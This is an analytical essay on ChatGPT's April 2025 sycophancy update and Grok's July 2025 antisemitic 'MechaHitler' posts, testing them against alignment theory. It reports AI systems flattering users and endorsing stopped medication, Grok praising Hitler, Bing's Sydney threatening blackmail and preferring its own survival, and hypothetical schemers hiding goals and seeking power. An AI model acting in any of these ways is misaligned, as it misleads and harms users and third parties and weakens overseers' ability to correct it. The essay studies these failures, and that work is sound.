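# The 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy update and Grok's "MechaHitler" posts: misalignment, poor judgement or company choices?

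## The two incidents and three explanations of them

ChatGPT, run by OpenAI, and Grok, run by Elon Musk's company xAI, are chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in ordinary language. Grok answers publicly on Musk's social network, X, as well as in private chats. Each chatbot uses a large language model, a system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next likely word. In 2025 both companies released changes to their chatbots and withdrew them within days. After an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, ChatGPT flattered its users and endorsed their bad ideas. About ten weeks later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

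Observers disagree about what kind of failure the two incidents were. Some think the models had poor judgement. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, had long warned that training can reward the wrong thing, and many of them saw the incidents as examples of this. Others blame choices that OpenAI and xAI made. The disagreement matters in practice because making a model more thoughtful would fix poor judgement but wouldn't stop a company from writing a bad instruction.

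### ChatGPT, April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and revised it several times before the April 2025 update. BGR reprinted that update's release note, in which the company listed better memory and problem-solving along with "subtle changes to the way it responds". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

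OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin described the Sunday-night repair on X the next day. He wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote, according to VentureBeat's *Ex OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025).

The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. In the best documented example, a Reddit user proposed a business selling literal excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and "absolutely brilliant". The software developer Willison reproduced the reply in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and linked to the prompt, so readers could check how little the user had done to provoke the praise. Other reports were more serious. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a user who wrote of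 having stopped taking medication and of hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after an hour of conversation, GPT-4o began to insist that the user was a messenger from God.

Most of these examples reached the public as screenshots, which anyone can crop or stage, so Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported only that ChatGPT "appeared to say" it was proud of a user for coming off medication. The evidence for the general pattern doesn't depend on any one screenshot, though, because OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put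 ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

### Grok, July 2025

X users ask Grok questions by tagging @grok, which replies with a short public post. xAI configures this account separately from the private Grok chat. In the weeks before the incident, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. In June he asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, and the replies included Holocaust denial and conspiracy theories, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that Musk meant to use the replies as training material.

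On Friday 4 July, Musk announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly." That weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the change to Sunday 6 July. But Axios found an antisemitic reply from 5 July, in which Grok repeated the trope about Jewish control of Hollywood and attributed the harshest part to unnamed critics. If both dates are right, the first offensive reply came before the new instructions.

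The worst posts came on Tuesday 8 July. A troll account under a Jewish-sounding name had mocked children who died in floods at a Texas summer camp. Grok identified a woman in a screenshot by that name, though the screenshot came from a video that, as far as NPR could tell, had been on TikTok since 2021. It then treated the surname as evidence about Jews in general and repeated a catchphrase from antisemitic memes. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the "problem", Grok named Hitler, and in a later reply it described the measures of the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a name from the video game *Wolfenstein*, and other users got it to write violent sexual fantasies.

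Grok's replies were inconsistent. Several users pointed out that it had misidentified the woman, and it admitted the error. It then resumed its antisemitic remarks about her, and CBS News noted that it sometimes did so in the same conversation.

xAI deleted posts, took the "politically incorrect" line out of the system prompt, and stopped the account's replies that afternoon. The page *groks instructies*, which carries a copy of the company's later statement, has the shutdown at about 3:13 PM Pacific time. For a while Grok could answer only with images, and then those stopped too. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Late that Friday night xAI apologised, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation, which traces the episode to a change in code that went live at about 11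 PM on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours.

Readers need to be even more cautious with the Grok screenshots than with the ChatGPT ones, because thousands of people could try to provoke an outrageous reply and publish only the successes. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, granted that users had cherry-picked and partly engineered the examples, and added that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions that don't appear in a screenshot. He also found cases from the same days in which Grok gave answers unwelcome to the American right. By all the reports he had seen, the private Grok chat behaved normally throughout. The record therefore shows that @grok could produce such posts, and did so often enough for xAI to switch it off, but not how often a typical question would have drawn one.

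### How a company makes an assistant

To say where these failures came from, one needs a rough picture of the stages at which they could have entered.

Developers first build a base model by feeding a network of adjustable numbers an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusting the numbers until the network predicts the next word well. The base model has no settled character and can continue almost any kind of writing, including hateful writing, since people have published plenty of it. The software engineer Goedecke writes in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard to give LLMs the right personality* that the base model contains "a vast sea of human text with many characters", and the later stages select among them. The character that a model's answers express is its persona.

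Post-training turns this text-predictor into an assistant. OpenAI describes two steps. Developers first train the model on ideal responses, which people or existing models have written. Then comes reinforcement learning: the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developers adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. A reward signal may score correctness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules, or whether users like the answer. OpenAI combines several signals with different weights and has not published the formula, but the simplest way to picture it is a weighted sum. For an answer *x*,

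R(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x)

where each *r* is the score from one signal and each *w* is the weight that the company gives it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the weights. Suppose a user writes that they have stopped their medication, and the model can reply with a gentle warning or with applause. The warning scores 0.9 for soundness and 0.3 for user approval, while the applause scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on soundness and 0.2 on approval, the warning gets 0.78 and the applause 0.50, so training favours the warning. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the warning gets 0.54 and the applause 0.70, so training favours the applause. This happens even though nobody asked for flattery and a company has good reason to care about both soundness and approval.

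Unlike training, the system prompt leaves the trained numbers alone. It becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a company can rewrite it in minutes and see the effect at once. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, warned NPR against thinking that models precisely understand these instructions, since they are still predicting words. The user's message, earlier turns of the conversation and, for @grok, other posts in the thread come after the system prompt, and the model continues from these too, even when the thread is vile.

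### Three explanations and their tests

Shallow judgement means that a model fails to notice or weigh the considerations that matter in a case, without being systematically drawn towards a wrong goal. An assistant with this fault might congratulate a user on their honesty and miss that they had described a psychiatric emergency. Shallow judgement differs from a lack of information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, illustrates the latter with an assistant that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. In the medication exchange, by contrast, the user had stated the relevant facts.

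Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward signal scores highly and what the developer wants. The model may then learn exactly what the signal rewards and so behave in ways the developer did not want.

A company choice is a decision by the firm that trains or runs the model, such as writing an instruction or releasing an update despite a warning. Every release involves such a decision, so company choice explains an incident only if one can identify a particular decision without which the behaviour would not have appeared or reached the public.

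Each explanation leads one to expect a different pattern.

| If the cause was | Errors should look | They should grow with | They should fade with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow judgement | Patchy, and wrong in various directions | Harder or less familiar cases | Time to reflect, or a second look |
| Reward misspecification | Tilted towards whatever the signal scored highly | More training on the same signal | Retraining on a corrected signal |
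| Company choice | Matched to a specific instruction or decision | Stronger wording or wider release | Reversal of that instruction or decision |

The difference between patchy and tilted errors has an exact form. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrow a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

They put the same question to a model many times, usually at least thirty, and compare the answers with a known correct one. Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence, runs from 0, where the model errs the same way every time, to 1, where its errors follow no pattern. If an assistant applauds the decision to stop medication in 28 of 30 attempts, its error is mostly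 bias. If it gives the proper warning in 21 attempts and applauds in 9, its typical answer is right and its failures come from variance.

Public screenshots cannot provide this measurement because each of Grok's replies followed a different message in a different thread. Its switches between apology and insult look like variance, but a model that reliably copies the tone of its surroundings would look just as erratic. The measurement requires running the same prompt repeatedly.

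The length of a model's reasoning is not a good test of the prediction about reflection, because a long chain of thought does not show that the model has reflected well. Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that was scatter. When the researchers split the answers to each science question by median length, the longer half had markedly more scatter in its errors but was about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors somewhat less scattered, as did combining several answers into one. A fair test of shallow judgement is to give the same model more room to reason, or ask it to check its first answer, and see whether it makes fewer errors. The study covered neither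 GPT-4o nor Grok, and it measured the make-up of errors, which can change without their number falling.

A bad reward, a standing instruction to be provocative, or a false belief learned in base training would each push every answer the same way, so bias alone does not identify the cause. The direction of the errors would point to the reward. A model whose training favoured user approval should err by agreeing too much and hardly ever by contradicting a user who is right, and this bias should grow as training on that signal continues.

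Both companies acted so fast that their reversals, which might have been the clearest test of the explanations, are hard to interpret. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it undid the new training and the decision to release it at once, so the recovery that followed fits either explanation. The Sunday-night change to the system prompt is more informative because it left the model alone. OpenAI credits that change with mitigating "much of the negative impact", but still began the rollback the next day. xAI removed a suspect instruction and silenced the account on the same Tuesday, so outsiders couldn't see whether removing the instruction would have been enough.

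The three explanations are compatible because they concern different stages: what the model does with a case, what its training rewarded, and what the company decided. A company may choose to give user approval more weight, so that the reward no longer matches what it was meant to encourage. Training then produces a model that fails to act on warning signs when a user wants praise, and the company releases it. If any one of these steps had not occurred, the harm might not have happened, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages that add up to a hundred. Evidence can show whether changing one step, with the others held fixed, would have changed the outcome.

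Shah and colleagues' categories overlap in the same way. They sort risks from AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and say that these areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. They place sycophancy under misalignment and give two possible reasons for it. Human raters may have given better marks to answers that matched their own views, or part of the model may infer what the user feels and let that influence its judgement. The first reason concerns the training process and the second concerns the model's internal workings. One could easily produce the other, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the two may not be clearly separable.

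### Misaligned with what?

Whether the incidents were "misalignment" depends on what the model was supposed to be aligned with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, remarked that if somebody had predicted in 2005 that a company could accidentally make an AI proclaim itself MechaHitler, he would have said they were making too much of a show of their pessimism. James Medlock, a commentator on X, quipped in a reply quoted by thezvi that it looked to him like "a case of succeeding at alignment, given Elon's posts".

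In the joke, alignment means agreement with the intentions of the company or its owner. Shah and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense. They call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and they stretch "knowingly" to cover any cause that lies in the model or its training. By that definition, Yudkowsky had the better argument. He replied that the posts served neither Musk's interests nor his intentions, and that X had immediately pulled Grok's ability to post. thezvi agreed, though he expected that he would have disliked what Musk did intend. Goedecke calls both incidents failures "of degree, not of kind", because OpenAI wanted users to feel good and Musk wanted a more right-wing Grok, and both got more of this than they wanted. That seems right but incomplete, because a company rarely has a single intention. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published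 statement of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI's training also rewarded answers that users liked. GPT-4o's behaviour went against the Model Spec but matched part of what the training rewarded.

Alignment can also mean serving the user's interests, and GPT-4o failed most clearly in this sense. A person who has stopped taking medication and hears signals through the walls may enjoy praise and still be worse off for it. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback", in effect conceding that what pleases a user today may not be good for that user. Grok's failure fits this sense badly, because many of the people who prompted it on 8 July wanted the posts they got. The posts harmed others, including the woman in the screenshot and Jews in general.

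Judging that injury requires a standard that neither the company nor the user sets, namely ordinary ethics. Praise of genocide would be wrong even if xAI had ordered it and every reader had asked for it. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that "all models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences", but nothing guarantees that those ideals are decent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) raise the same worry about much more powerful future systems in *Misalignment or misuse?*, arguing that many current techniques for making an AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk that people will use it for catastrophic ends. A chatbot that follows bad instructions will behave badly, so if Medlock had been right about Musk's wishes, better alignment in the company's sense would have made Grok worse.

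## What alignment theory predicted before 2025

Before the two incidents, alignment researchers had published warnings that look much like what happened. Some argued that training on an imperfect score would produce models that please people instead of helping them. Others argued that a chatbot plays whatever character the surrounding text suggests, and that some of the available characters are vile. A warning counts as a prediction only if it specified what to expect under stated conditions and ruled something out.

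### Optimising an imperfect measure

The older argument comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) quotes his 1975 remark that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For instance, exam marks are a fair sign of learning until teachers start teaching to the test.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) applied Goodhart's law to machine learning using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot's designer notices that it uses more bleach when it cleans more, so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can now earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

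They also explained why sensible designers settle for such measures. The designer wants to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office, but nobody has time for that after every training example. The designer therefore substitutes a quicker question, such as "does the user seem happy when they see the office?" A user's rating of a chatbot's answer is a similar measure. The paper appeared nine years before the GPT-4o update, and one of its six authors, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI.

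A little notation makes the argument exact. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let r\*(x, y) be the answer's value by the developer's real standard, which nobody can observe directly, and let r̃(x, y) be the score that training uses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that appeared after both incidents, uses these symbols and calls the mismatch between the two the proxy gap, Δ. If we write the gap as a simple difference, then

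r̃(x, y) = r\*(x, y) + Δ(x, y)

and training can raise the score by raising either term. It can make answers better, or it can find answers that score better than they deserve.

A gap can be harmless. If Δ were random noise, the highest-scoring answers would still be better than average, though not as good as their scores indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant called this regressional Goodhart, one of four varieties that *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Two of the others are more troubling for a chatbot. In causal Goodhart, good answers earn approval, but a chatbot can also raise approval in ways that don't improve the answer, such as praising the user. In extremal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated over the ordinary range but not beyond it.

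The extremal case is easy to picture with invented formulas. Let *w* be the warmth with which an answer treats the user's idea. Suppose that ratings rise in step with warmth, while warmth helps the user at first and then crowds out criticism:

r̃ = w  and  r\* = w − w²

Between w = 0.2 and w = 0.4, the rating doubles and the real value rises from 0.16 to 0.24, so a developer who compares the two will find the ratings trustworthy. The real value peaks at w = 0.5. At w = 1, the rating is twice as high as it was at the peak, but the real value has fallen to zero. At w = 1.2, the answer does harm. Training adjusts the model using only the rating, r̃, so nothing in the process stops w from rising past 0.5.

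Researchers had evidence for this pattern before 2025, mostly from systems much simpler than ChatGPT. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found it across a wide range of environments. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in nine settings, and the agents exploited the flaws in five of them. The paper adds that this can happen suddenly. A flawed reward often, but not always, leads to trouble, and nobody could have calculated from the theory which update to ChatGPT would go wrong.

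The proxy argument predicts that if a company trains a model hard enough on approval, the model should come to agree too much, after a period in which approval and quality improved together. GPT-4o's flattery fits the direction of this prediction, but the flattery alone can't establish whether OpenAI rewarded approval that heavily.

Amodei and colleagues also considered using several rewards at once, as OpenAI later did, because a combination may be harder for a model to exploit. They warned that some bad behaviour might still satisfy all the rewards. Flattery is a plausible example, because a company's raters may enjoy it as much as its users do.

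If a bad reward were just a mistake by whoever chose it, the whole matter would be a company choice. Amodei and colleagues thought instead that bad objectives have general causes, such as the difficulty of observing what one really wants, and that these causes would affect competent designers too. I find this convincing as an explanation of why approval is a tempting reward, but it doesn't excuse releasing the result. They also pointed out that developers of fairly simple systems can detect such faults in testing and correct them without much harm.

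Besides bad rewards, *Concrete Problems* has a separate category for accidents in which the objective is right but the training data are poor or the model isn't capable enough. That category would include an assistant whose shallow judgement made it miss an oddly worded psychiatric emergency. Anyone who cites the paper's warning about bad rewards as having foreseen the GPT-4o affair therefore has to show that the errors leaned towards approval.

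### Cotra's saints, sycophants and schemers

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) uses "sycophant" to mean something more specific than "flatterer". Cotra asks the reader to imagine being an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, judging candidates only by interviews and trial periods. Some candidates are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants want to please the child in the short term or satisfy the letter of the instructions, whatever happens later. Schemers have plans of their own and behave well only to get the job.

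The child stands for the people who train a powerful model, and hiring stands for training. Cotra uses "sycophant" for a model that pursues human approval literally and single-mindedly. In her examples, a financial adviser model puts its clients' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent, and a biotechnology model secretly releases pathogens so it can quickly produce the cure.

Training might select such a model because it rewards performance regardless of how the model achieves it. Cotra illustrates this with an invented object called a "thneeb". Suppose that every thneeb in the training pictures has the same shape and is red. Given a choice between a red object of another shape and a thneeb-shaped object of another colour, people usually pick the thneeb-shaped one, but neural networks usually pick the red one. Both rules work perfectly on the training pictures, so training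 does not correct a network that has learned the colour rule.

Approval works the same way when the evaluators judge correctly, and a saint and a sycophant earn the same marks. When the evaluators are fooled, the sycophant earns more. Across all the training examples, a skilful sycophant therefore does at least as well as a saint, and better if the evaluators make mistakes it can exploit.

Optimists, as Cotra reports them, doubt that training will produce a model of this kind just because such a model would earn higher marks. They expect it to produce a model that has roughly learned what its trainers intended. Such a model might, for example, answer honestly even where nobody can check, because honesty is the simplest rule that fits the cases people can check. Some optimists doubt that models will have long-term goals, and expect them to act largely out of habit. Cotra called her own view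 "fairly unstable", though she gave significant weight to the pessimists' view.

GPT-4o matches her sycophant only in part. It gave approval-seeking answers when approval and the user's interests diverged, much as one would expect from her argument. But her sycophant is competent enough to lie, cover up bad news and tamper with cameras so that the results always look good. A model that sought approval this competently would also have noticed that many people dislike gushing praise, and would have given them drier answers. GPT-4o's praise for a business plan for excrement on a stick was so lavish that users laughed at it. This looks more like a habit of flattery than the pursuit of approval as a goal. One could tell the two apart by checking whether the model becomes blunt with users who reward bluntness.

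A commenter asked whether sycophants come from a badly chosen objective or from a model that learns the wrong goal despite a good one. A reply, evidently from Cotra, said that she had a bad objective in mind, assuming naive training on human feedback. Her sycophant is therefore a case of reward misspecification, and finding one would point to the training signal as the cause.

### Models as players of characters

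The proxy argument explains much less about Grok, since nobody supposes that xAI was rewarding praise of Hitler. An account of how chatbots acquire characters seems to fit better. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the fact that a base model continues text. If the text opens with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say next, so the model plays that part.

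However, the opening description is short, and the conversation keeps growing. Each new message adds to the character or overrides it, so a user can lead the chatbot, on purpose or by accident, into playing a quite different one. The characters it can play come from the novels, film scripts, interviews and articles in its training text. For example, a conversation that resembles a love triangle will tend to make the chatbot play a rejected lover.

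The model also doesn't settle on one character at the start. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player in the game of twenty questions who hasn't chosen an object. The player gives consistent answers and, when the guesser gives up, names an object that fits them. If the guesser asks for that last answer again, the player may name a different object. In the same way, many characters remain possible at any point in a conversation, and each reply rules some of them out. On this view, an abusive reply doesn't expose the model's true self, because the model has none.

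Shanahan and colleagues' main example was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Users soon reported that the chatbot, a version of GPT-4 known as Sydney, had threatened one person with blackmail and declared its love to another. When asked to weigh a user's survival against its own, it reportedly answered, "I would probably choose my own." The researchers interpreted this as the chatbot playing a familiar character, the machine that fights to survive. They added that a threat made in character can do as much damage as a sincere one if the chatbot can send email or spend money.

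Nardo (2023) made a bolder claim in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, on the forum LessWrong, that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The effect is named after Waluigi, the wicked counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. Nardo argued that rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them, and that stories with a hero usually contain a villain to match. Also, describing a character in detail takes a lot of information, but turning it into its opposite takes very little more, because one only has to reverse the traits.

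Nardo also conjectured that conversations drift towards the villain and stay there. He reasoned that a single vile reply rules out the hero, while a polite reply doesn't rule out the villain, who may be pretending. Commenters disputed the mathematics. Suppose one character is always polite, another is polite half the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Each polite reply doubles the odds on the always-polite character, so they reach 1,024 to 1 after ten. At the start of the conversation, the chance that a rude reply will ever come is 50%, not 100%. Another commenter answered that a model can use only a limited amount of text. If it could take account of only the last ten replies, the odds would never rise above 1,024 to 1, and a rude reply would come in a long enough conversation. Nardo eventually conceded that the change isn't inevitable.

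As evidence, Nardo cited published Sydney conversations in which the chatbot turned hostile and never turned friendly again. But these came from a list of examples of Bing behaving badly, and people who collect such examples have little reason to include conversations that ended well. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, another LessWrong post, disputes the main claim as it applies to simple traits. It argues that if both a trait and its opposite are already common in the training text, training for one doesn't make the other easier to produce.

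### Did anyone predict Grok?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay embarrassed the company in public before Sydney did. On Wednesday 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, which imitated a young American woman, on Twitter (now X). The company promised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it (Fortune, 2016). Within hours Tay was repeating racist remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users, and by Friday its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

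Tay is the closest precedent for @grok in its setting, since both answered strangers in public on the same network, where users provoked the bots for fun. Business Insider's *Microsoft says it faces 'difficult' challenges in AI design* quotes Lee as calling the challenges "just as much social as they are technical". After Tay, any company running such an account could foresee that users would try to make it say hateful things, which is a reason to hold xAI responsible for its precautions, whatever happened inside the model. Tay isn't much of a test of the role-play explanation, though, because Microsoft built it years before chatbots like ChatGPT and meant it to learn from its users, whereas a model like Grok can change its manner from one thread to the next without further training.

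Read literally, the role-play account predicted some of what happened on X. It implies that how a chatbot behaves depends on its instructions and the surrounding text, so two services with different instructions should behave differently, and hateful threads should draw hateful replies. By all reports, the private Grok chat stayed normal while @grok did not, which fits this account. The name "MechaHitler" also fits, since it belongs to an existing character that the training text would have supplied.

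But the account gives no way to predict which character will appear, how strong a push it takes, or how often the push will succeed. Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to base models and thought it unclear how far it applies after the further training that every commercial chatbot receives. In 2023 a reader of their paper could have predicted that somebody would be able to coax a chatbot like Grok into playing a Nazi, but not that a weekend's changes would make it do so often enough for xAI to switch it off.

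Explanations written after the event are even looser. Goedecke describes a "personality space" in which using training and instructions to push a model towards one character also moves it into neighbouring ones. He supports this with emergent misalignment, the finding that training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model broadly harmful. In his account, xAI pushed Grok to the political right, and it moved further, to MechaHitler. He gives the same explanation for Google's image generator, which produced pictures of Black Nazis in early 2024 after Google had pushed it towards diversity. But the idea would fit equally well if Grok had become mildly conservative and stayed there. Until somebody can measure in advance which characters are neighbours, it only describes an overshoot after it has happened.

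Nardo's theory makes a more specific prediction, that pushing a model one way makes the opposite easier to reach, and it fits the evidence less well. xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok went much further in that same direction. A defender could answer that earlier training against hatred had created the hateful character and that the new instruction only released it. But if the theory can explain both an overshoot and a reversal, it doesn't predict either one. Grok also repeatedly apologised and then resumed its insults, sometimes in one conversation, which counts against the conjecture that a single vile reply removes the decent character for good.

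Role-play may partly explain ChatGPT's behavior too. When a user spends an hour hinting that they are a prophet, a disciple is a natural part for the model to play. But this can't be the whole explanation, because users had been telling ChatGPT such stories before April 2025, and ChatGPT praised excrement on a stick after a single message. OpenAI's update had changed how the model responded to the same kind of text.

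### Hidden goals and power-seeking

The predictions that most alarmed alignment researchers were about schemers rather than sycophants. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* borrows Cotra's three types of model but concentrates on the schemers. Cotra describes how one might arise. A model learning to design drugs does well by understanding physics and chemistry, and comes to value that understanding for its own sake. Later it works out that it is in training and that people would correct this interest if they saw it, so it behaves helpfully until it is free to do as it likes.

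*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar sequence for systems with broadly human-level abilities. A model trained on a flawed reward learns to exploit the flaw knowingly, because it understands its own situation. It also develops goals that reach beyond its training, and finally seeks power to achieve them.

| Prediction | ChatGPT, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
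|---|---|---|
| Hard training on a proxy damages the real goal (Amodei and colleagues) | Right direction; the cause depends on what OpenAI rewarded | The posts alone don't point to any particular reward |
| A model pursues approval and hides bad news (Cotra's sycophant) | Flattery, but no sign of concealment | Eager compliance with some users, in full view of everyone else |
| A chatbot takes its character from the text around it (Shanahan and colleagues) | Plausible in long conversations | Good fit, though the theory doesn't say which character or how often |
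| Training for a trait makes its opposite easier to produce (Nardo) | No sign of it | Poor fit, because Grok overshot its instruction |
| A model hides its own goals and seeks power (*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*) | No sign of it | No sign of it |

The last row needs careful reading because a successful schemer would behave well for as long as its developers could correct it. Good behaviour therefore can't prove that a model has no hidden goals. Conspicuous public blunders are nearly the opposite of what a schemer would choose, and we can learn little from them about whether later, more capable models will scheme.

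Some researchers who worry about hidden goals think visible faults are the easy part of alignment. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that if developers only had to train away behaviour they can readily detect, alignment would be at the "trivial" end of the difficulty scale. Its author is positive about the alignment of current models but very worried about future ones. By this reasoning, GPT-4o's flattery is weak evidence for those larger worries, because users spotted it within days and OpenAI withdrew it.

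Those who take the incident more seriously reply that the mechanism is the same and only the stakes are lower. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats flattery and tampering with the evaluator as different ways of exploiting the same gap between the score and the goal. Amodei and colleagues had expected such problems to worsen as rewards became more complicated and systems acted over longer periods.

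Both sides can be right, because the feared outcome requires several steps and the incident is evidence about only one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thought it 90% likely that approval training would produce models that exploit their evaluators' mistakes. If it did, they thought it 40% likely that more capable models would do so knowingly and conceal it, and if that happened too, 30% likely that such models would seek power. The probability of all three steps is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 11%. If GPT-4o made the first step certain, the figure would rise to 12%. Someone who agreed about the later steps but had given the first only a 20% chance, perhaps because they trusted companies to choose good rewards, would have to move from about 2% to 12%. The incident should therefore have changed the minds of people who doubted the proxy argument far more than those of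 people who already accepted it.

Cotra thought it very unclear whether punishing a sycophantic model after the fact would make it honest or teach it to hide its sycophancy. OpenAI's quick rollback couldn't settle that, because the company restored an older model instead of training the flattery out of the new one. The rollback did show that a company can withdraw a bad release when users complain loudly enough. Finding out whether training removes flattery or only makes it subtler requires looking at later models.

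## OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, and what insiders added

GPT-4o's flattery fits the proxy argument only if OpenAI had been rewarding approval heavily enough to cause it. OpenAI more or less said it had, in two posts published within days of the rollback. Current and former employees who spoke to reporters later in 2025 agreed on the main point, but said that the problem was older, and the warnings before the update launched were clearer, than OpenAI's account suggested.

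### The new reward signal

OpenAI published the first post late on 29 April, as it was finishing the rollback. It said it had adjusted ChatGPT's default personality and had relied too much on short-term feedback. It mentioned that its training uses users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, but didn't explain what part they had played in this update. Willison called this post "relatively thin" and was delighted with the fuller one published on 2 May.

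According to the second post, OpenAI staff test many small adjustments to the training process separately, combine them in one model, and evaluate that model for launch. In April the adjustments included better use of user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI said the new signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but conceded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't say in the post what the primary signal measures.

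OpenAI's account is the most direct evidence of reward misspecification in the affair, because OpenAI trained the model and identified both the reward and the direction in which it pushed. Former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky and doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a blog post that collects reactions to OpenAI's explanation.

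VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also acknowledged while taking questions on Reddit just after the rollback that giving too much weight to short-term feedback had been a mistake. Georgetown Law presents her words "didn't bake in enough nuance" as an admission about user feedback. In VentureBeat's version, she was talking about earlier efforts to stop models from making things up, which had left them hedging compulsively, so the remark is weaker evidence than it looks.

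### How harmless changes can add up

OpenAI thought that the changes in the update had together made GPT-4o sycophantic, although each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Let *w* be the weight on approval, and let the primary signal have the rest of the weight:

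R = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval score

The candid reply then scores 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one scores 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The two are equal when 0.8*w* = 0.3, so training favours flattery once *w* passes 0.375. Suppose *w* starts at 0.1 and two teams each propose adding 0.2 to it.

| Version | w | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | Candour |
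| Either change alone | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Candour |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattery |

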